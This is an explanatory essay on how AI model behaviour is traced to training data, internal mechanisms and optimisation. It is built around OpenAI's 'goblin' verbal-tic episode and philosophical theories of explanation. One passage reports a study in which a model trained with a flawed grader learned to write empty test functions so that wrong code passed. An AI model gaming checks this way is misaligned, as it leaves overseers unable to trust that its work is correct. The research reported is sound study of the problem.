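# Training data, internal mechanisms and optimisation as explanations of AI model behaviour

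## What are we asking when we ask why a model behaved as it did?

To explain an AI model's behaviour is to say why it produced one kind of output and not another. Most of the models in question are large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and continue it one small piece at a time. Engineers choose a network design, a body of text and a training procedure, and the procedure sets billions of numbers inside the model. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour down as rules, the people who built it can find that behaviour as puzzling as anyone else does. They usually look for an explanation in the training data, in the finished model's internal mechanisms, or in the way training searched for a solution. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what counts as an explanation, and much of that argument applies to AI models with little change.

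### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually full account of one such puzzle. In November 2025, after the company launched GPT-5.1, ChatGPT users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff began to count its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to count those words too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, which seemed a curiosity at the time.

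With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the creatures became much more common, and this time the staff found that they clustered in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could then choose. Nerdy's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, described a playful and unapologetically nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as ChatGPT's other responses.

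OpenAI suspected that the goblin mentions came from the training behind the Nerdy personality. Part of that training was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring rule (the reward) grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Although that reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion without the prompt as with it.

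OpenAI also described a feedback loop: some of the rewarded answers contained the tic, the model then produced it more often, and some of the model's own answers went into the example data for later training. The company retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. For Codex, OpenAI fell back on an instruction, printed in The Decoder's article *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

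"Why did the model write 'goblin'?" can mean at least three things. A user who gets one odd answer may want to know why the word appeared there. An engineer may want to know why the model has the habit at all. Whoever trains the next model will want to know why a habit that was rewarded under one prompt appeared under others. OpenAI answered the second question by explaining that a reward favoured creature words, and the third by explaining that the habit transferred and that reusing the model's own outputs reinforced it. On the first question, it offered little beyond the system prompt, which can trigger the word but doesn't explain why the model responds to that prompt in that way. OpenAI's account doesn't identify a component inside any of the models that promotes the word, or describe a search for one.

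OpenAI's researchers have methods for such a search. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) compares a model before and after a fine-tuning that made it misbehave. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many components, few of them active at once, and first picks out the components whose activity differs most between the two versions. A similar inquiry into the goblin case might have found a component that becomes active just before the model produces the word, and without which the model does not produce it.

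### From data to output

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds to an input. Given a *prompt*, the text it has to continue, the network processes it through a stack of layers, and the intermediate numbers it computes are its *activations*. These are computed anew for every prompt, using weights that stay the same from one conversation to the next. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The software usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The same prompt can therefore produce text that mentions a goblin in one run and not in another, even though the model hasn't changed.

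Training begins from weights that a random-number generator supplies. During *pretraining*, the long first stage, the network predicts the next token across a vast body of general text, and a *loss* measures how badly it does. The usual loss for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next: about 0.7 if the model gave it one chance in two, about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. *Gradient descent* works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves all of them a small step that way:

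new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

The optimiser is the exact rule for taking these steps. *Fine-tuning* is later, shorter training that shapes particular behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example answers and the loss works as before. Reinforcement learning, another way to fine-tune, uses a score instead of examples and strengthens whatever earns the score. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a deliberately flawed grader. It accepted any answer whose own test function ran without an error, so a test function that checked nothing earned as much as a correct program. After training, 49.8% of the model's answers under the training prompt combined a wrong solution with a test that still passed.

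A *random seed* is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. It settles the starting weights and the order in which examples arrive, and two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different weights. The whole sequence comes to this:

data + starting weights + data order + objective → final weights

final weights + prompt + random draw → output

"Objective" here means the loss or the reward, whichever the training uses. The arrows simplify what happens in practice. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own outputs, and in OpenAI's loop, outputs from one round of training became example data for another.

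### Why this rather than that

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the *explanandum*. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that we have not fully stated an explanandum until we say what we are contrasting it with. One of his examples, which he credits to unpublished work by Bengt Hannson, is the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Someone who stresses "apple" is asking why Adam ate that and not some other fruit in the garden. Someone who stresses "eat" may be asking why he did not hand the apple back to Eve untouched. "Because he was hungry" answers only the second question. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the contrast-class, and people usually leave it unstated.

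Changing the alternatives can leave a why-question without an answer. Van Fraassen's example is paresis, which only some people with untreated syphilis develop. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis and his brothers do not, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But the question of why he has it and the other members of his country club do not has no answer, because they all had untreated syphilis too.

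Lipton's *Making a Difference* turned this into a working rule. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, the *foil*, we need a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. A drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. If we ask instead why India had a famine when other countries with the same drought did not, the drought doesn't explain it, but the Indian government's failure to store food may.

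Under this rule, different findings from OpenAI answer different questions about the goblins. If we ask why Nerdy responses mentioned goblins more than other responses did, we can cite the Nerdy prompt, which the other responses lacked, and the reward the model had earned for creature words under it. If we ask why GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 in responses without Nerdy, we can't cite the prompt, because neither model had it. The example data for GPT-5.5 could explain the difference if they contained more mentions of goblins than the data for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI reports only that they contained many. If we ask why goblins appeared rather than dragons, the audit doesn't help, because it compared answers that had the creature words with answers that lacked them. OpenAI also did not say why the reward scored goblins well.

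The word count also needs a comparison, and the fair one is with writing for similar purposes and readers. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and warns that raw frequency cannot establish one. A model that helps someone run a fantasy game ought to mention goblins. When OpenAI's staff checked for other creatures, they classed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The question is therefore why goblins appear where comparable writing would have none.

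A test can mislead when it measures a different behaviour from the one that needs explaining. Shortly before OpenAI published its account, Twitter users were guessing at the cause of the goblins. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that a few of the people who rate answers for training liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their taste; others blamed programmers' slang. An online post, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, put short questions to five GPT models, ten times each. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned a goblin in ten replies about fantasy and adventure. The post took this as evidence against an origin in reward training on human ratings, and leaned towards the idea that coding personas bring the goblins out. OpenAI then traced the habit to a training reward. The post's counts were sound, but they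 were relevant to why a model names one animal rather than another when asked for an animal, not to why it used goblin metaphors in chatty prose.

On van Fraassen's account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* summarises it, an answer to a why-question only has to favour what happened over the alternatives. An older tradition also wanted an explanation to show that the event was to be expected. Forty years of heavy smoking help to explain lung cancer even though they do not make it probable. In the same way, a reward can explain a language model's goblin metaphors even if any single response is unlikely to contain one.

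### What would have made a difference

Contrast alone does not rule out factors that explain nothing. A falling barometer favours a storm over calm weather but does not explain the storm, and van Fraassen granted that attention to contrasts does not remove this difficulty. The philosopher James Woodward's answer, *interventionism*, ties explanation to what would happen if something were changed. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets it out, C causes E if some possible *intervention* on C would change E or its probability. The intervention must affect E only through C. Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand does not change the weather. Similarly, birth control pills do not explain why a man who takes them does not become pregnant, because he would not become pregnant without them either. In Woodward's terms, explaining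 an outcome means being able to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" about it.

By that measure, the evidence in the goblin case is uneven. The 66.7% figure is a correlation, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may bring up fantasy more often. The reward audit is better evidence because it held the task fixed. It resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in everything except the suspected cause. Lipton models contrastive explanation on that method, but notes that real cases seldom differ in only one respect. Two answers to the same task differ in much more than one word. Perhaps the answers with goblins were more playful throughout, and the reward favoured playfulness rather than goblins. Testing this would require changing only the one word in an answer and scoring it again. OpenAI's repair was an intervention on training,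 but the company removed the reward and filtered the data together, so even a successor free of goblins would not show which change had mattered.

Zhao and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on this kind of spread. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that always included the word "Goblin", and varied the system prompt used in training from model to model. Qwen3-4B, trained under "You are a helpful assistant", used the word in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under other prompts. So a habit learned under one prompt can spread to others, much as OpenAI reported.

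How far the habit spreads depends on the training prompt, however. When that prompt described a playful mentor, the habit's rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under it than the average under other prompts, so the habit was largely confined to the prompt used in training. This fits somewhat poorly with OpenAI's account, since the Nerdy prompt also described a playful mentor. The two cases differ in the size of the model and in the kind of training (examples in one, rewards in the other), and either difference could explain the discrepancy. The habit may also have spread at OpenAI more through the reuse of outputs than through direct transfer.

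Nobody outside OpenAI can check, and even inside the company a clean test would require retraining a large model with one thing changed. Because such tests are expensive, much of the evidence about model behaviour comes from small models, changes to late stages of training, or estimates of what a change would have done.

### Data, mechanism and optimisation

Interventionism gives a plain way to define the three kinds of answer, by what one would have to change.

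A *data cause* is a feature of the training data such that changing it would have changed the behaviour. It may be one example, a set of examples or a statistical property of the whole dataset. The examples full of goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data are a candidate.

A *mechanism cause* is a component or process inside the trained model that, if changed, would change the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues looked for one by activation patching. While a goblin-trained model read its prompt, they replaced its activations at one layer with those of the same model before fine-tuning. When the habit was limited to its training prompt, replacing the activations at that prompt's position removed much of the habit. In a model whose habit had spread beyond that prompt, this did little, but it worked to replace the activations at the short marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is the same in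 every conversation.

An *optimisation cause* is a feature of the training process that made one solution more likely than another that fits the same data. It could be the objective, the reward, the optimiser, the order of the data or the starting weights. Every example in Zhao and colleagues' training data carried the same prompt, so a model could fit the data by always writing "Goblin" or by writing it only under that prompt. They kept the examples and added a term to the loss that penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour when no system prompt was present. The goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%.

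These kinds of explanation overlap more than their definitions suggest. In another version of the experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the loss unchanged but mixed the original model's own answers into the training data, and the rate under other prompts was 4.0%. The version that changed the objective instead had nearly the same result. Since either change could have stopped the leak, it would be a mistake to ask whether the leak was really a matter of data or of optimisation.

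Van Fraassen borrowed a case with the same structure from Norwood Russell Hanson. A driver dies in a crash. The physician attributes the death to haemorrhage, the barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake, and a town planner to the tall shrubbery at the bend. All of them may be right, but they ask different questions. The planner takes the brakes as given and asks about the view of the road, while the carriage-builder does the reverse. In van Fraassen's words, "What the one varies, the other keeps fixed". Judging which of several true causes makes the best explanation requires separate standards.

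## Do the three kinds of answer compete?

The physician and the town planner can both be right about the crash. For AI models, though, there is an argument that explaining behaviour by internal mechanisms makes the other two kinds of answer redundant. The data and the optimiser affect a model only by setting its weights, so someone who has the weights has everything that training left behind. It isn't obvious why they should care how the weights got their values.

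### The argument from the weights

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs), treats a model as a function from inputs to outputs. The weights specify that function completely, and the training data have no place in it. If we know the weights and the prompt, then learning what the model trained on does not alter the probability of any output:

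P(output | weights, prompt, data) = P(output | weights, prompt)

The vertical bar means "given". In philosophers' terms, the weights *screen off* the data from the output. More generally, B screens off A from C when P(C | A and B) = P(C | B), which means that once we know B, also knowing A doesn't help us predict C.

Hans Reichenbach used this idea to deal with misleading correlations. He proposed that when two simultaneous events are correlated, an earlier common cause screens off the correlation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*). This is why a falling barometer does not explain a storm. Once we know about the drop in air pressure that caused both, the barometer reading adds no information about the storm. If this reasoning is sound, it seems to apply to training data too, because once we know the weights, the data add no information about the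 output.

The equation seems correct if we are careful about what counts as the prompt. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes a language model, which returns probabilities for the next token, from the larger system that uses it to produce a finished text. Such a system might look up a document that was also in the training data. The data would then affect the output through the lookup as well as through training, and the equation would hold only if we counted the document as part of the prompt. This is a matter of definition. The main problem is the step from "adds nothing to the prediction" to "explains nothing".

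### Same weights, different histories

Two models trained on different data can, in principle, have exactly the same weights. Training usually computes each step from a small batch of examples and moves the weights by the average of the changes computed for each example, and very different batches can have the same average. If two examples would move a weight by 3 and −1, and two others by 0 and 2, either pair moves it by 1. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, used this to forge training histories. They took the record of a training run, found the batches that contained a given example, and looked for batches without it that would have produced almost the same step. They argue that the match can be arbitrarily close. Since computers store weights to a limited precision, two datasets with no example in common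 could then, in principle, produce identical weights.

Two models, A and B, could reach the same weights from different training data. A's data might include a set of stories full of goblins that B never saw. No test that starts from the finished models could tell them apart. For every prompt, they would give each possible output the same probability, and removing the same component from each would have the same effect. Further training on the same examples would also change both in the same way, as long as the optimiser starts afresh (some optimisers carry over a running average of earlier steps).

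But suppose someone had taken the goblin stories out before training. This would have changed A but not B, which was never trained on them. (Taking examples out always means training on something else instead. If the replacements had been B's matching examples, A would not have changed either.) So A and B have the same mechanism causes but different data causes, and the goblin stories can explain A's habit but not B's. Thudi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about *machine unlearning*, the attempt to make a model forget some of its training data. They argue that whether a model has learned from an example depends on the process that produced the model, and that nobody can establish it by inspecting the weights alone.

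None of this works unless the weights are exactly the same, because a small difference in weights can cause a large difference in output. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) gives the example of a model that only multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*. If *a* is 1,000 and the input is 1, changing *b* by 0.001 changes the output by 1.

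Alkhatib and colleagues are also willing to set aside a model's training history. They prefer a model that trained on a person's data, but comes with a statistical guarantee that it will rarely reveal private facts about them, to one that never trained on those data but may still reveal such facts. They also note that models have reproduced copyrighted material without having trained on it explicitly, so excluding material from the training data does not guarantee that it won't appear in outputs. This is reasonable advice about what to certify, but it does not answer a person who finds their address in an output and asks how it got there.

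### Causes that work through other causes

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the equation can be true while the data still matter. Suppose that training with a certain reward produces weights with a verbal habit 90% of the time, and training without it produces them 10% of the time. A model with the habit uses the word in 20% of its answers, and a model without it in 1%. Then:

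P(word | reward) = 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.181

P(word | no reward) = 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029

Once we know that a model's weights have the habit, the probability of the word is 0.20 whether or not the reward was there, so the weights screen off the reward. Adding the reward still makes the word about six times as likely, but it does so entirely through its effect on the weights, as we should expect of anything that happens in training.

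Reichenbach's theory allows for this. In the version that he and Patrick Suppes developed, an event is a cause of a later one if it raises the later event's probability and nothing *earlier or simultaneous* screens it off (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition*). The air pressure drops before the barometer does and screens it off from the storm, so the barometer doesn't count as a cause of the storm. The weights come after the data, so the data can still count as a cause of the model's behaviour even though the weights screen it off. *Probabilistic Causality* describes how Reichenbach also used screening off to define when one event lies causally between two others. The middle event must screen off the first from the last, and the first must still be relevant to the last when the middle event isn't held fixed. By that standard, the equation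 is evidence that the weights lie causally between the data and the behaviour.

The argument from the weights would also rule out too much. The last step in computing a token turns a list of activations into probabilities. Given that list and the weights used in that step, knowing what happened in the earlier layers adds nothing to the prediction. If screening off were enough to make a cause irrelevant, nearly every circuit and component that interpretability researchers study would be irrelevant, along with the training data. Anyone who wants to keep the middle of the network in the explanation but leave out the training data needs a reason other than that the nearer cause makes the remoter one redundant.

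The equation does imply that a model's history is useless for predicting its response to a prompt if you can run the model on that prompt. But people who can't run it on every prompt haven't worked out everything its billions of weights will make it do, and knowing what it was trained on may help them choose which prompts to try.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

Biologists are used to having two explanations of one trait, each of which can be complete in its own way. In 1961 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished *proximate* causes, the physiological and environmental factors at work in an animal, from *ultimate* causes, the evolutionary forces that gave its species the trait. For example, a female may choose one male over another both because his more intense signal raised her hormone levels and because, over many generations, females with that preference had more vigorous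 offspring.

On a strict reading of Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes, a model's mechanism, training data and optimisation are all proximate causes of its behaviour. Data and optimisation fit poorly as ultimate causes because Mayr's ultimate causes act on populations over generations, while training changes a single network. Training is closer to an animal's growing up and learning, which biologists usually class as proximate. The ultimate causes of a model's behaviour would be such things as which network designs other engineers copied and which products sold.

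Mayr also thought biologists could study the two kinds of cause largely independently. In 1980 he wrote that working out how a genetic program produces an organism's traits "tells us absolutely nothing" about the steps by which natural selection built the program. Kevin Laland and colleagues object that causes run in both directions. Peahens' preferences shape the peacock's tail over the generations, and the tails affect which preferences spread. A proximate fact about how peahens choose serves as the ultimate explanation of the tail. Defenders of Mayr reply that this confuses an evolutionary explanation with a mechanistic one.

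Models trained by reinforcement learning give Laland and colleagues an even clearer case, because the model writes the answers that the reward then grades:

weights now → answers → rewards → later weights

We can still ask separately how any one version of the model works and how it came to work that way, and the explanation is not circular once we date each step. But Mayr's claim that the two questions are independent fails. A reward can strengthen only answers that the model already gives at least occasionally, so explaining why training produced one habit and not another requires knowing what the earlier model tended to write. OpenAI's feedback loop, in which the model's outputs went into later example data, shows the same dependence over a longer period.

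### Tinbergen's four questions

Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, proposed a finer division in 1963. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, took it up as a way to organise research on machines, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) rewords the questions for AI models:

| Question | Asked about eyesight | Asked about a model |
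|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The lens focuses light on the retina | What inside the machine causes the behaviour? |
| Development | Nerve cells need light to connect properly | By what datasets, training methods and design did it acquire the behaviour? |
| Function | Sight helps an animal find food and avoid danger | What purpose does the machine serve, or what does it bring about? |
| Evolution | The vertebrate eye began with a blind spot, and no useful intermediate form led away from it | What incentives shaped the dominant models? |

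This scheme groups data and optimisation under development, although an experimenter can change one without changing the other. Zhao and colleagues, for example, stopped a habit from leaking by adding a term to the loss while leaving the data unchanged. Not everyone places the training objective under development, either. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) compares it with the evolutionary pressures on an organism and recommends inferring a system's likely properties from the problem it had to solve, which sounds more like a question about function.

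Both placements make sense because the loss has two roles in a language model. Predicting the next token is the task the network is good at, and the error in that prediction also determines how the network changes at each training step. These roles are separate in animals, where the process that shaped the species differs from the process by which the individual learns.

The comparison with animals is weakest for function. *Machine Behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes functional consequences as those that make particular machines more or less common. Such consequences may explain why polite chatbots spread, but they won't explain a verbal tic that nobody asked for and that users complained about, which is more likely to be a side effect.

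### How it arose and what it consists of

The philosopher Wesley Salmon's division between two aspects of explanation fits models better. The *etiological* aspect traces an event's causal history, and the *constitutive* aspect describes the internal mechanisms that account for its nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Craver and others who made mechanisms central to the philosophy of science kept the constitutive aspect. On most of their accounts, the parts of a mechanism causally affect one another, but they make up the whole rather than cause it, as pistons and cylinders make up an engine.

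On this division, data and optimisation are part of a model's history, and its circuits are part of its constitution. Explanations of the two kinds don't compete, just as an account of an engine's pistons doesn't compete with an account of the factory that fitted them. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) similarly describes the properties of the training data and the internal mechanism as two paths to an explanation of the same system.

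The fit is still imperfect, because a circuit is also part of a causal history. When a model answers a prompt, activity in one layer causes activity in the next. A description of those steps is etiological in Salmon's sense, though it covers the fraction of a second between prompt and token instead of the months of training. Training and mechanistic explanations can therefore both be causal. It is better to distinguish them by whether they describe the process that made the model or the one it carries out.

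### Triggers and structures

Fred Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause to argue that beliefs and desires can explain behaviour even if nerve cells cause every movement. The distinction is useful whether or not he was right about beliefs. A *triggering cause* sets a process off, and a *structuring cause* shapes the system so that the trigger has that effect. Dretske (2004), *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, gives the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine a friend's garage door that opens when the day gets warm. The heat bends a strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts a motor. However much detail we add to this account of the triggering cause, it won't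 explain why someone wired a thermostat to a garage door, perhaps to let the dog out in warm weather.

For a language model, the prompt is the natural candidate for the triggering cause, and training is the structuring cause. Dretske's main example closely resembles reinforcement learning. A rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Gradually, an internal state that accompanies the light comes to cause the pressing. Similarly, rewarding a certain style of answer only under a certain system prompt can connect whatever the network computes from that prompt to that style.

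Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, notes that a structuring cause is also a triggering cause of the system's being wired as it is. Whether a cause is triggering or structuring therefore depends on the effect being explained, so saying that prompts trigger and training structures is only a useful first approximation. A training example triggers a change of weights and structures later responses. A system prompt arrives long after training and triggers nothing until the user writes, but it is a structuring cause relative to the user's message because it helps determine what that message will trigger.

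Dretske used the distinction to argue that an internal state comes to cause a movement *because* of what the state indicates, so that its meaning helps to explain the behaviour. Frank Hofmann and Peter Schulte argue instead that the real structuring causes are facts about which things occurred together. Zhao and colleagues' patching results support them, at least for models. The system prompt and the marker that opens the assistant's turn had each occurred together with "Goblin" in training, and the habit could come to depend on either, although the marker doesn't indicate which prompt is present. We can tell from the training examples that *some* such connection would form, but to find out which one, we need to look at the model's internal mechanisms or at the optimisation.

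Ludwig's objections concern reasons, but two of them also apply to training histories. Suppose you became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes. You would still explain their opening a window by their wanting fresh air. Dretske's account can't allow this, because it takes such an explanation to refer to a history of learning. Similarly, if a model's weights had come together by accident five minutes ago, its behaviour would have causes in its mechanisms but none in training data. Ludwig's other objection is that a belief has no fixed effect. Believing that you have insulted me might make me hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. Likewise, a history that explains why an internal state produced one response in training does not by itself explain a different response that the same state helps to produce later. This seriously limits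 explanations that cite only the data, because people mostly ask about behaviour that nobody trained for directly.

This shows that citing a structuring cause often leaves a gap in the explanation, which a mechanism can fill, but the distinction between triggering and structuring causes still holds.

### Selection and the individual

Training resembles natural selection closely enough that another dispute, about what selection can explain, is relevant here. In *The Nature of Selection*, Elliott Sober argued that natural selection cannot explain why an individual organism has its traits. He compared it to a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but any one child can read because of that child's lessons. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, identifies the exact contrast at issue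 as this organism having the trait rather than the *very same* organism having a different one.

Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, reconstructs the argument, to which Denis Walsh and Joel Pust added. Suppose each organism in a population has one parent, and selection favours trait G over trait B. One organism, Daughter, inherited G from Mother. If selection had favoured B, Mother might have left no offspring, and Daughter would never have existed. Or Mother might have reproduced anyway, and Daughter would still have had G. Daughter does not have B in either case. So selection does not explain why Daughter has G rather than B, if explaining this requires that different selection would have given her B. The argument assumes that Daughter could not have had another mother.

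Karen Neander replied that selection is cumulative. *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* explains her point with a species whose genes go from A1, B1, C1 to A2, B2, C2, one mutation at a time. Selection spreads each new version through the whole population before the next mutation occurs, so B2 arises in an organism that already has A2. That combination would have been far less likely if A2 had stayed rare. Selection therefore helps explain why the full sequence exists to be inherited, and Neander argues that this makes it part of the full explanation of why a living individual has the trait.

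Birch accepts Sober's claims about what would have happened but criticises the test. Suppose that leaves on the line in London and a drivers' strike in Paris both keep a traveller from reaching Paris. Removing only one of these obstacles would not have got the traveller there, so by Sober's test neither explains the failure. The same problem arises for a dark moth whose parents had the gene for dark colouring. If selection against pale moths is so strong that pale parents would have died young, then with pale parents this moth would not have existed, so it is false that it would have been pale. The test therefore implies, absurdly, that the parents' genes are irrelevant to the moth's colour.

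The moth example is a good reason to distrust the test, and the same problem affects data causes. If two sets of examples are each enough to produce a behaviour, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a careless experimenter will conclude that neither matters. To see the effect of one set, the experimenter must leave the other out.

Sober's argument barely applies to gradient descent, which changes one network rather than selecting networks that happen to have a trait. It therefore corresponds to the lessons, not the admission rule. The same network would have turned out differently with other data, which meets the condition in Sober's test.

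This assumes that a network stays the same individual while its weights change. If a model is just its final weights, a network without the habit would be a different model, so no training history could explain why this model has the habit rather than lacking it. But then editing the weights couldn't remove the habit from the model either, because the edit would produce a different one, and few engineers would accept that. Helgeson argues in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions* that both sides of the biological dispute need a theory of what makes an individual the same individual. With AI models we can at least choose one openly, and the natural choice is to treat a network as the same model throughout a training run.

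Choosing among finished runs is real selection. Suppose a company trains twenty models that differ only in their random seed. Three of them pick up a habit that testers happen to like, and the company releases one of the three, run 7. If we ask why the *released* model has the habit, the testers' taste is part of the answer, since with other testers the company might have released a run without it. If we ask why run 7 has the habit, Sober is right that their taste is irrelevant, because run 7 had the habit before anyone tested it. "The released model" and "run 7" name the same thing, but the two questions involve different contrasts: the first compares run 7 with other runs the company might have released, and the second compares it with how run 7 itself might have turned out.

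Neander's case is stronger for the next generation of networks. If the company trains a new network on run 7's answers, its earlier choice of run 7 helps to explain why the new network has the habit. Sober's side assumes that Daughter could not have had a different mother, but the new network could have started from the same random weights and learned from a different run's answers.

### When two answers are rivals

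Explanations compete when they give incompatible accounts of the same contrast, whether or not they are of the same kind. Before OpenAI's report, most guesses about the goblins were about training, but they still competed, because raters' taste and programmers' slang can't both be the main source.

A data explanation and a mechanism explanation can also compete. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) describes a model that fails to give a fact. Perhaps the fact was not in the training data and the model never learned it, or perhaps the model learned it but the wording of the prompt kept it from coming out. Both explanations address why the model failed to give the fact rather than giving it, and they exclude each other. The first implies that nothing inside the model stores the fact, while the second implies that the fact is stored,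 and so that the model picked it up from somewhere.

Rewording the prompt is an easy way to test such a dispute. If a reworded prompt reliably brings out an obscure fact, the model had learned it. If fifty rewordings fail, that suggests a gap in the training data, though another might still work. Searching the data also helps, but finding the fact there shows only that the model *could* have learned it.

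The conflict is sharper when a model's training history leads researchers to expect a mechanism that they then fail to find. Sometimes they do find it. Human text follows grammatical rules, for example, and *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) reports general agreement that language models represent parts of speech and grammatical relations, and that these representations measurably affect what the models do. But the paper also warns that a model may fail to recover the process behind its training data, even when that process is simple, well defined and present in the data.

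Suppose that developers train a model on millions of sums, all worked out by adding column by column and carrying, and explain its correct answers by saying that it learned to carry. Their explanation is about training, but it also implies that something inside the model does the carrying. If researchers look for that mechanism and don't find it, the developers can fairly answer that the search may have missed it. That defence is weaker if the researchers find a different mechanism, one that matches each sum to similar sums from training, and the model also fails on numbers longer than any it was trained on. The training sums would still be the cause of the model's correct answers, but the developers would have been wrong about what it learned from them and wrong to trust it with longer numbers.

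## How can a behaviour be traced to training data?

The direct way to test whether some training examples caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without them, keeping everything else the same, including the starting weights and the order of the remaining data. Researchers call this *counterfactual retraining*.

Few people can afford to run this test, because it requires retraining the model. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) searched 5 million pieces of pretraining text for the documents behind two models' answers, and they describe exact retraining as intractable. Testing the documents one at a time would have taken 5 million training runs for each model, and could have missed documents that matter only in combination. Removing one document among millions also makes so little difference that a change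 of random seed would probably hide it. Researchers therefore mostly estimate what retraining would show, which they call *training data attribution*.

### Influence functions

One tool for tracing a behaviour to training data is the *influence function*, which estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or slightly less. Statisticians had influence functions long before there were language models. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) sets out the derivation.

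Suppose training has found the weights θ* that give the lowest average loss L over N examples. Now give one of the examples, z, an extra weight ε:

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to −1/N cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to removing it. Setting ε to 1/N adds a second copy.

At the minimum the gradients of all the examples balance, so their average is zero. A small ε upsets the balance by ε∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and the weights have to move until the average gradient has changed by the same amount in the opposite direction. How far is that? The answer depends on the *Hessian*, H, a table of second derivatives that records how fast the average gradient changes as the weights move. So H times the change in the weights must roughly equal −ε∇L(z), and therefore:

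change in weights ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix version of dividing by it. Usually we care less about the weights than about some behaviour f, such as the log-probability of "goblin" after a certain prompt. Multiplying by the gradient of f converts the one into the other:

change in f ≈ −ε ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example z. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts it into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the data constrain the weights less. Multiplying by ∇fᵀ, the transposed gradient of the behaviour, gives a single number that indicates whether this change makes the behaviour more or less likely. Since ∇fᵀH⁻¹ is the same for every training example, a researcher can compute it once and use it to score a whole collection of documents.

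### An example small enough to check

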